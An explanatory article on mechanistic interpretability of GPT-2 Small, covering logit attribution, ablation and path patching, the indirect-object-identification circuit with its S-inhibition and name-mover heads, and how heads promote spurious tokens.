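# How attention heads divide work in a transformer, and how other components filter what they write

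## How a transformer's parts add up to a prediction

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a model's weights and internal activity how it computes those probabilities.

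Many small units in a transformer each add to a running total that determines the prediction. These additions are often imprecise, and a unit that raises the score of the right token may also raise the scores of several wrong ones. These wrong increases are called spurious promotions here. Trained models often predict the right token anyway, so something else in the model must prevent, outweigh or cancel many of these promotions. Any component or step that does this counts as a filter. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, especially GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Findings about one model may not hold for another.

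### The working parts

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

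A layer has two blocks, attention and then an MLP. Attention is the only place where information moves from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted sum over the current position and all earlier ones. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head's output at position *i* is

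$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{i} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $X$ stacks those vectors for all positions up to *i*, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one.

The two matrices in the formula do separate jobs. The QK circuit ($W_{QK}$, for query and key) compares the current position with each candidate to determine where the head attends. The OV circuit ($W_{OV}$, for output and value) determines what the head writes, given what it attends to. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. On the second run, each head is a linear map from what it reads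 to what it writes. A head's output can therefore change because its attention moved or because the content at the attended position changed, and these need different explanations.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add. This is equivalent to the usual textbook description, which concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one big output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head. Papers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 0.10 of GPT-2 Small is the eleventh head in the first layer.

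The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a dot product of the residual stream with an input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and uses the resulting activation to scale a fixed output vector:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, and only the amount it writes varies. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because MLP layers are nonlinear, a full transformer remains nonlinear even when its attention weights are frozen, unlike the attention-only toy models that Elhage and colleagues analysed.

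### The logits as a sum

After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is the embedding plus everything the heads and neurons wrote there. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit.

Without the normalisation step the accounting would be trivial. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so multiplying the sum by $W_U$ equals multiplying each head's and each neuron's output by $W_U$ and adding up the results. Normalisation complicates this. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

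$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants, so all of these fold into the unembedding. The division by $\sigma$ is the awkward part, because $\sigma$ depends on every component at once. The standard move is to take the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run and hold it fixed. The logits are then exactly a sum of component contributions, plus a constant from $\beta$.

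Direct logit attribution reads off one term of that sum. For a component with output $c$ and a token $w$ with unembedding column $u_w$,

$$\text{DLA}(c, w) = \left(\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma} \odot \gamma\right) \cdot u_w$$

Researchers can split a prediction into contributions as small as the architecture allows. A neuron's contribution is its activation times a fixed number for each possible next token, up to the shared scale. A head's output is a sum over source positions, so its contribution can be split by the earlier token each part came from. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does this to study how models recall facts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split but leaves out the normalisation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) likewise replaces the local slope of the normalisation with the identity.

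With the scale frozen, the sum is an exact breakdown of the logits on one run. It can be well off as a prediction of how the logits would change if a component's output were missing from the final sum, because removing that output changes $\sigma$ and so rescales everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the predicted and actual changes in the correct next token's logit on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. It was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned with every LayerNorm replaced by a fixed linear map. An attribution score from an ordinary model is therefore best taken as a rough guide to the size of a component's direct effect. The score also misleads in other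 ways, some of them worse, when later components respond to the one being studied.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, and splits that word's logit into contributions from the attention and MLP layers. When the model obeyed, the MLP layers contributed +9.7 and the attention layers −1.2. When it disobeyed, the contributions were +12.4 and −0.8. The late attention layers do lower the forbidden word's logit, but the MLP layers raise it by much more. Oddly, the two contributions add up to +8.5 even in the cases where the model avoided the word.

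### Why promotion is always relative

The oddity goes away once logits become probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Adding the same constant $k$ to every logit multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by $e^k$, which cancels. A component that adds 5 to every token's logit therefore does not change the prediction. A logit of 8.5 is high or low only relative to the other logits, and "this head promotes Paris" always means that it promotes Paris relative to other tokens.

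For this reason, many studies report the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that it is the natural unit for a transformer. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference by adding a vector to the residual stream, but the resulting change in probability depends on what the other components have already written. They estimate that the same +2 on a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

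In this example with invented numbers, a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Component A writes before component B.

| Token | A writes | Probability after A | B writes | Total logit | Probability after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | +3 | 57% | −0.5 | 2.5 | 77% |
| France | +2.5 | 35% | −2.5 | 0 | 6% |
| Rome | +1 | 8% | 0 | 1 | 17% |

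A promotes Paris, the correct token, but it also promotes France, which belongs to the same topic and is not a city. B lowers the logit of Paris, but the probability of Paris rises by about 20 points because B lowers the logit of France by far more.

B looks harmful if we consider only its attribution to Paris. It contributes +2 to the difference between Paris and France, which makes it look like one of the most helpful parts of the model. It contributes −0.5 to the difference between Paris and Rome, so it looks mildly harmful in that comparison, and it is, because Rome's share doubles. All three calculations are correct, but the result depends on the choice of comparison token, so a claim that a component "suppresses" or "helps" is incomplete unless it specifies that choice.

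### Changing a component to see what it does

Attribution describes a run that already happened. To find out what a component is needed for, researchers replace its output and let the rest of the model recompute. This is called ablation, and its variants differ in what they substitute for the original output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros to test what happens when the component contributes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero is not a neutral value for a head. Later layers may never have received a residual stream with that output missing, so some of the damage may have little to do with the task.

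Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. This removes the component's response to the particular prompt but keeps its usual contribution, so the ablation tests whether that response matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation as a way to lower the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation.

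Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. It is the most precise of the three methods when the second prompt is well chosen. For example, a head's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in" can be replaced with its output on "The Colosseum is in". The head's information that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, is the same for both prompts, so any change in the answer comes from its information about the landmark.

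Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, a more general technique that copies activations from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the opposite direction, which takes three runs. The model first runs on the clean prompt (Eiffel Tower), with all activations saved. It then runs on the corrupted prompt (Colosseum), and then on the corrupted prompt again with one component's clean activation put back. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. They score the result as the fraction of the lost logit difference that the patch restores, usually between 0 and 1.

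Patching corrupted values into a clean run (noising) shows which activations the model needs to keep the behaviour, while patching clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which are enough to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, interprets the two modes the same way and reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting prompt. The two modes can give very different results. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising only one changes nothing because the other still works, so both look unimportant. Denoising either one restores the answer, so both look important. If the answer needs both heads, these results are reversed.

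The choice of measure also matters, especially for finding filters. Zhang and Nanda patched heads in GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task, using swapped names as the corruption. They detected only one of the two heads already known to work against the right answer when they measured probability, but both when they measured logit difference. Logit difference can rise because the right token's logit rises or because the wrong token's logit falls, so it helps to look at the separate logits as well. *APP* (2025) warns that circuits (sets of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour) found by automated search may also omit components that lower the answer's logit.

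Ordinary patching also can't distinguish what a component wrote to the logits from what later components did in response, because a change to a component reaches everything downstream. Path patching separates the two by changing only what one component sends to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it on GPT-2 Small. The procedure saves activations on an original and a new prompt. It then reruns the original prompt with the sending head's output taken from the new prompt and the other heads frozen at their original values, and records the input that reaches the chosen receiver. A final run gives the receiver that input, lets the rest of the model recompute, and measures the logit difference. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and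 colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to any set of paths, so researchers can state which paths matter and test how well those paths alone reproduce the model's behaviour.

The Paris example shows what path patching adds. Suppose B writes only in response to A. With both in place, Paris leads France by 2.5 logits. Zero-ablating A also stops B from writing, so the lead drops to 0 and A seems to be worth 2.5. Removing only A's direct path to the logits, with B's input unchanged, lowers the lead to 2. A's own writing is therefore worth 0.5, and the other 2 comes from B. If B writes the same thing regardless of A, A is worth 0.5 in both experiments. Kadem and Zheng note more generally that the effect of removing one component can depend on whether another is present, in which case importance does not belong to either component alone.

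### Three ways to deal with a wrong promotion

In the example, A's +2.5 for France is the spurious promotion, and subtraction by B is only one of the possible remedies.

The model could instead influence A before it writes. An earlier component might change the residual stream so that A's QK circuit attends to a different position, or so that A reads different content from the position it attends to. If A then writes France +0.5 instead of +2.5, with its other two writes unchanged, Paris gets 82% without any contribution from B. Attribution on such a run would show nothing unusual about A and no negative entries, so a researcher would have to trace A's inputs to find the filter.

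Other contributions could instead outweigh the mistake. If A stays as it was, B is removed, and a third component adds +2 to Paris alone, Paris goes to 91% and France to 7%. The +2.5 for France is still in the sum at full size, but France loses because Paris now has a higher total.

The remaining possibility, shown in the table, is that a later component subtracts the wrong promotion. This is the easiest to spot because the attribution shows a negative number for France. But that number isn't enough to conclude that B responds to A. B might lower the scores of country names after every prompt that asks for a city, whether or not an earlier head has promoted one. Distinguishing these two explanations requires an intervention on the path from A to B.

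## How attention heads divide a task: the name-completion circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task of predicting her name indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this task and found a circuit of 26 attention heads.

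The task is a good place to look for filters because the text contains two plausible answers. A head that copies names from earlier in the text would make both Mary and John candidates. Most of the circuit serves to keep John from becoming one.

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. They scored the model by the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They also made comparison prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These prompts have no single right answer because no name repeats. Wang and colleagues used them to get the replacement activations for path patching and the averages for mean ablation.

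A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The heads divide this work as follows.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | record the repeat and where the earlier "John" is |
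| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | record the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | move the name movers' attention off "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

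(The ICLR conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads. The full text lists these 26.)

### Detecting the repeated name

At "went", the previous-token heads attend to the word just before and write information about "John" into the residual stream there. A later head can then find a position that follows "John".

Induction heads do this search. An induction head continues patterns. If A is followed by B and A later appears again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability of B as the next token. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went". The circuit uses their output to detect that "John" has occurred before and to locate the earlier occurrence, rather than to predict "went". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode this information. Duplicate-token heads reach the same result more directly, by attending from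 the second "John" to the first.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the S-inhibition heads, which they had already identified and which attend to the second "John". To find which earlier heads supply the information that the S-inhibition heads read there, they path-patched every earlier head's route into the S-inhibition heads' values. Patching four of these heads lowered the logit difference. Two of them (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John", and the other two (5.5 and 6.9) attend to "went". Patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with less focused attention (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). The researchers then went back one more step and found the previous-token heads by patching the routes into the induction heads' keys at "went".

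Path patching shows that a head matters on these prompts, but not that it does the job its name suggests. To check this separately, the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10 failed the test. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name.

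### Copying whichever name gets the attention

The repeated name matters because it affects which name the name movers in layers 9 and 10 copy. Wang and colleagues path-patched each head's route to the logits and found large effects in only a few late heads. Replacing what head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sends to the logits sharply lowers the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name. The more attention they give a name, the more they write in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

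The researchers then tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This simulates the head's output if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was in the top five in more than 95% of the 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

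The test contains no information about which name is correct. A name mover's OV circuit copies "John" just as it copies "Mary", so the head is useful on this task only if something directs its attention to the correct name. The two negative name movers instead lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

### S-inhibition: a filter that acts before the head writes

S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) change where the name movers attend. Each one adds some vector $s$ to the residual stream at the final "to", from which a name mover computes its query. If we hold the normalisation scale fixed, the name mover's score for an earlier position $j$, before the softmax, changes by

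$$\Delta\,\text{score}_j = \frac{s\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The filter works if this change is strongly negative at "John" and close to zero at "Mary".

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a name mover scores "Mary" and the first "John" equally and ignores everything else, so each gets half the attention. Suppose also that it adds 4 to a name's logit when all of its attention is on that name. It then adds 2 to each name's logit, which favors neither. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score for "John" by 3, the attention splits 95 to 5, and the same head adds 3.8 to Mary's logit and 0.2 to John's. John's logit gains less because the head attends less to "John", not because anything subtracts from it.

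To find the heads that do the filtering, Wang and colleagues path-patched each earlier head's route into the name movers' queries, allowing routes through MLP layers but not through other heads. Patching head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". In a separate test, the researchers kept only the circuit's heads active and then removed these four. The logit difference fell from around 3 to 0.24, leaving "Mary" only slightly more likely than "John" even though the name movers were still in place.

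Patching results indicate that S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the queries of the heads that would otherwise promote the subject's name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer by GPT-5 that misdescribes this mechanism. The answer says S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" the subject's logit at the final position, which would mean they subtract from a promotion already in the residual stream.

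What do the S-inhibition heads write? They might carry the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the second name in the list"). Wang and colleagues separated these with altered prompts. They ran the model on a prompt in which one or both signals differed, took the outputs of the four heads, and patched them into the run on the original prompt. Replacing every name with a random one, for example, leaves the location correct and makes the identity irrelevant. Swapping the first two names leaves the identity correct and makes the location wrong. The logit differences after patching were:

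| Identity of the repeated name | Location correct | Location inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the wrong location, the model prefers John even when the identity signal is correct. The two effects roughly add. If $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for a correct location and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, then

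$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Location therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. It also seems to be a relative location: patching in outputs from prompts with a longer opening, where the distance between the two "John"s was the same, left the logit difference at 3.57.

The location signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with an altered location caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Patching in their outputs from prompts with different names in the same places caused less than 8% of that drop.

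If the filter responds to repetition, repeating Mary as well should disrupt it, even though a human reader would still find the sentence clear. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the failures. The filter evidently does not amount to understanding who is giving what to whom, though the mechanism is still somewhat unclear here because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens on the original prompts.

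### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. One was faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance when mean ablation removes every head outside it. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the original performance.

Completeness is a stricter test. Removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model should worsen both by the same amount. If it doesn't, the model has some means of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the two. A greedy search for sets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference being explained. These sets mix heads from several classes (one contains 9.9, 9.6, 5.8,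 5.5 and 2.2), and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit contributes to the task. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just passed, at 0.04 logits each.

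A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit includes the filters. It has 13 heads and leaves out all the backup heads, the heads with blurry attention, and both negative name movers, which work against the answer. Yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have picked it. Knocking out whole classes of heads exposed the problem, because the full model lost far less performance than the small circuit did. One reason is that knocking out all three name movers reduces the full model's logit difference by only 5%, since backup heads compensate for most of the loss.

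The tests also leave every MLP layer intact. Ablating the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the others does little, but ablating all of them together takes the logit difference to −1.1. So the 26 heads depend on the MLP layers to carry out the task, and the role of those layers remains unexplained. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

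### Narrow channels between heads

Path patching shows that head 8.6 affects head 9.9, but not what information passes between them. That information could be anywhere in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried to identify it from the model's weights.

They started from a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. For an earlier head's OV matrix $W_1$ and a later head's QK matrix $W_2$,

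$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly are also directions to which the later head is sensitive. On whole matrices it was mostly noise. Pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random pairs.

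The signal appeared once they split each matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads along a single direction $u_i$ and writes along a single direction $v_i$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. Merullo and colleagues scored the terms one at a time and usually found that one scored far above the rest. In S-inhibition head 8.6 it was term 2 (written 8.6.2), whose score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head. The other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the S-inhibition heads through two terms. The method did not work for the link from previous-token heads to induction heads, where no term stood out.

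A high score in the weights could be a coincidence, so they deleted the suspected channels and ran the model. They measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name, a difference that normally averages about 0.7. Deleting one of the 64 terms in a single head typically lowered it by 7 to 14%, though deleting head 7.3's term alone had little effect. Keeping only the top term in each S-inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3, which suggests that the channels carry a large share of the signal but not all of it.

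The most direct evidence comes from steering. Merullo and colleagues replaced an S-inhibition head's output with a multiple of the one direction its main term can write. For term 8.10.1, a negative multiple makes head 9.9 avoid the first name and a positive multiple makes it avoid the second, regardless of which name is correct. The S-inhibition head's own attention has no effect because its output has been replaced. This fits the earlier finding that location matters more than identity, and shows that a single number can encode the location.

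Interventions on narrow subspaces can mislead, because they sometimes work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, the researchers patched only these channels between pairs of minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead and switched the model to the other name in 35% of cases. On these two measures, a baseline scored −8% and 0%, and a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. Most of the signal that separates the two names seems to pass through these few directions.

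### What happens when a list gets long

One number is enough to choose between two names. Merullo and colleagues designed a shopping task to see what the same heads do with more candidates. The prompt lists objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one, as in "I will buy a cup, a pear and a pen. First I will get the pen, the cup, and then the". The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in the name-completion task.

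With more than two objects, varying a single channel moves head 9.9's attention only to the first or the last object. Varying three channels together can also move it to the objects in between. The researchers used one channel each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and, almost certainly, 8.10 (the text prints 8.6.10, which is one of the paper's controls). They stepped through a three-dimensional grid of settings and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most at each point. The space divides into regions, one for each place in the list, with the first and last objects at the ends and the others in wedges between them. The wedges get thinner as the number of objects grows, and begin to break up at around nine or ten.

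To test whether this affects the answer, they set the three channels to a point in the correct object's region. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. The gain was smaller for longer lists. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model fails on long lists partly because the items crowd this space. That is plausible for ten or twenty objects, where even the best setting does not reliably pick out the right one. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the unmodified model still gets 36% wrong with three objects, when the regions are large and clear. In that case the model fails to reach the right region, perhaps because of its strong bias towards the last item in the list. The intervention avoids this problem by using the position of the correct answer, which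 the model would otherwise have to compute. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also do worse on longer lists, though more gradually, and nobody has shown that they fail for the same reason.

The filter also operates outside names and shopping lists. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active where a writer should avoid repetition, such as after a comma in a list. In Pythia-160m, a small model from a different family, one S-inhibition head (6.6) similarly acts on one name mover (9.5), mainly through a single term.

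Heads other than the S-inhibition heads can also influence a name mover's query. By composition score, the strongest link into head 9.9 comes from head 8.3, which attends to words that could plausibly come next. It attends strongly to "pork" after "I see the pork. I am eating", but not when "drinking" replaces "eating". Adding head 8.3's main direction to the residual stream changed head 9.9's attention only slightly on average, and the effect was inconsistent from text to text. If the link is real, the name mover's attention depends both on heads that draw it towards suitable words and on heads that push it away from words already used.

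### The same circuit in smaller pieces

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reanalyzed the circuit with a method that did not start from the known head classes. They split each of GPT-2 Small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction, as in a singular value decomposition, but also has a gate that switches it on only for some tokens. Training pushes the active components to reproduce the matrix's output with only about 32 on at a time. The same gates must also reconstruct the residual stream, which ties each component to something the model represents. They then labelled components by the text that activates them, and traced the circuit on the single prompt about Mary, John and the store.

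Cao and colleagues found that head 8.6 works much as *Interpretability in the Wild* had described. At the second "John", it reads through two components that respond to names and pronouns, and respond more strongly to repeated ones. Their largest inputs include a duplicate-name component of head 3.0 and an induction component of head 5.5. Deleting one pair of components from head 8.6's query and key weights largely removed its attention to the second "John".

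They then followed the signal into name mover 9.6, where two components dominate the query that attends to "Mary". Three components of head 8.6 contribute most to both: one that suppresses certain names, one that promotes male pronouns, and one that is active when the next token is a name. This agrees with the path-patching result that S-inhibition heads act on name movers through the query. The evidence is weaker than it may look, though, because each contribution is a score calculated on one prompt, ignoring the LayerNorm between the heads. The score multiplies the strength of what one component writes by its overlap with what the other reads. The study made deletions inside each head but did not cut the link between them, so the causal evidence for that link is still the path patching from 2022.

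In the decomposition, the component of head 8.6 with the largest estimated effect on the answer promotes female pronouns but contributes little to head 9.6's query. Head 8.6 apparently does something useful besides redirecting that name mover, but Cao and colleagues did not find out what.

They also found no component specific to "Mary". Head 9.6 picks up information at "Mary" mainly through a component for women and female names. That component raises an output component that predicts a female name and lowers one that predicts a male name. Taken at face value, this would mean that the name mover moves the gender and some other part of the model supplies the name itself.

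This is probably an artefact of the prompt and the method. The researchers ranked components by their effect on Mary's logit minus John's, and gender is enough to separate those two names, though it would not separate Mary from Susan. The 2022 copying test also counts against the idea that the heads pass on only gender, since a head that did so could not put the exact name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time. Cao and colleagues suspect that some of their components are too coarse, and suggest that more components per matrix might help with a similar gap in head 5.5. The identity of the name may also be spread over many components, none of which stands out.

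### What a comparison of two names leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the choice between Mary and John. But the model must also predict a name rather than a word like "the" or "her", which would be just as grammatical after "gave a drink to". The logit difference doesn't measure this, because raising every name's logit equally leaves the gap between Mary and John unchanged.

The comparison prompts also hide the information that a name comes next. They use the same templates with other names in the same places, so this information is identical in both runs and patching doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues point out that their mean ablation removes information about which name a head outputs but preserves the fact that it outputs a name. They did this deliberately to isolate the choice between names. As a result, an "ablated" head can still make names in general more likely,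 and a head that does only this would not have been included in the circuit.

Comparing only Mary and John leaves out much of the probability. Mary is more likely than John in 99.3% of cases, but Mary's average probability is only 49%. A gap of 3.56 logits makes one token about 35 times as likely as another, so on a typical prompt John would have perhaps 1 or 2%, and most of the remainder would go to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of its IOI prompts right. If "right" means the correct name is the model's top prediction overall, which seems likely, the model fails on about one prompt in five, and rarely because it ranks John above Mary.

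One lead is a component of head 8.6, identified in the 2026 decomposition, that is active when the next token is a name and feeds head 9.6's query. But its label comes from the text where it is active, and nobody has tested whether removing it makes names in general less likely relative to other tokens. That test would need a comparison token such as "the" and a second set of prompts in which the next word should not be a name.

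## Why a head that promotes the right token promotes others too

A name mover in GPT-2 Small copies whichever name it attends to, so it raises John's logit as readily as Mary's unless an earlier head redirects its attention. Heads in other tasks and models also raise wrong tokens with the right ones, for several reasons. A head determines where to attend separately from what to write, and it often has only part of the evidence for the right answer. Some heads do several unrelated jobs. A job can also require several heads, so the output of one of them can look wrong on its own.

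### Attention and output are separate

Elhage and colleagues found the simplest case in one-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. Each head's behaviour amounts to a long list of triples, each made up of an earlier token that the head attends to, the current token and a next token whose logit the head changes. They call these triples skip-trigrams because other text can come between the first token and the second.

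"Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are both useful skip-trigrams. Suppose one head handles both. When it attends to "keep" from a preposition $b$, it changes the logit of a next token $c$ by

$$\Delta \ell(c \mid b) = A(b)\, w(c)$$

Here $A(b)$ is the attention weight from the preposition to "keep", which comes from the QK circuit. The change in $c$'s logit per unit of attention, $w(c)$, comes from the OV circuit. The head therefore changes the gap between the two endings by

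$$A(b)\,[\,w(\text{mind}) - w(\text{bay})\,]$$

An attention weight is never negative, so this change can't have one sign after "in" and the opposite sign after "at". The head can favour "mind" after both prepositions, or "bay" after both, or neither. If it raises both words to complete the two phrases, it also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

Here is the effect after "keep … in", with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens:

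| Next token | Logit from "in" alone | Added by the head | Total | Probability without the head | Probability with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0 | 2 | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| mind | 0 | +3 | 3 | 11.9% | 70.5% |
| bay | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The head is useful because it makes "mind" the most likely word. It also makes "bay" about six times as likely as before. The head adds the same amount to both words' logits, so "mind" is 20 times as likely as "bay" with or without it. That ratio comes entirely from the first column of numbers.

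If "in" alone gave "bay" a logit of 0 as well, the two endings would tie at 42% each. To restore the 20 to 1 ratio, another component would have to add 3 logits to the gap between "mind" and "bay" after "in", because $e^3$ is about 20. After "at" it would have to subtract 3, so it must be a component that reads the preposition.

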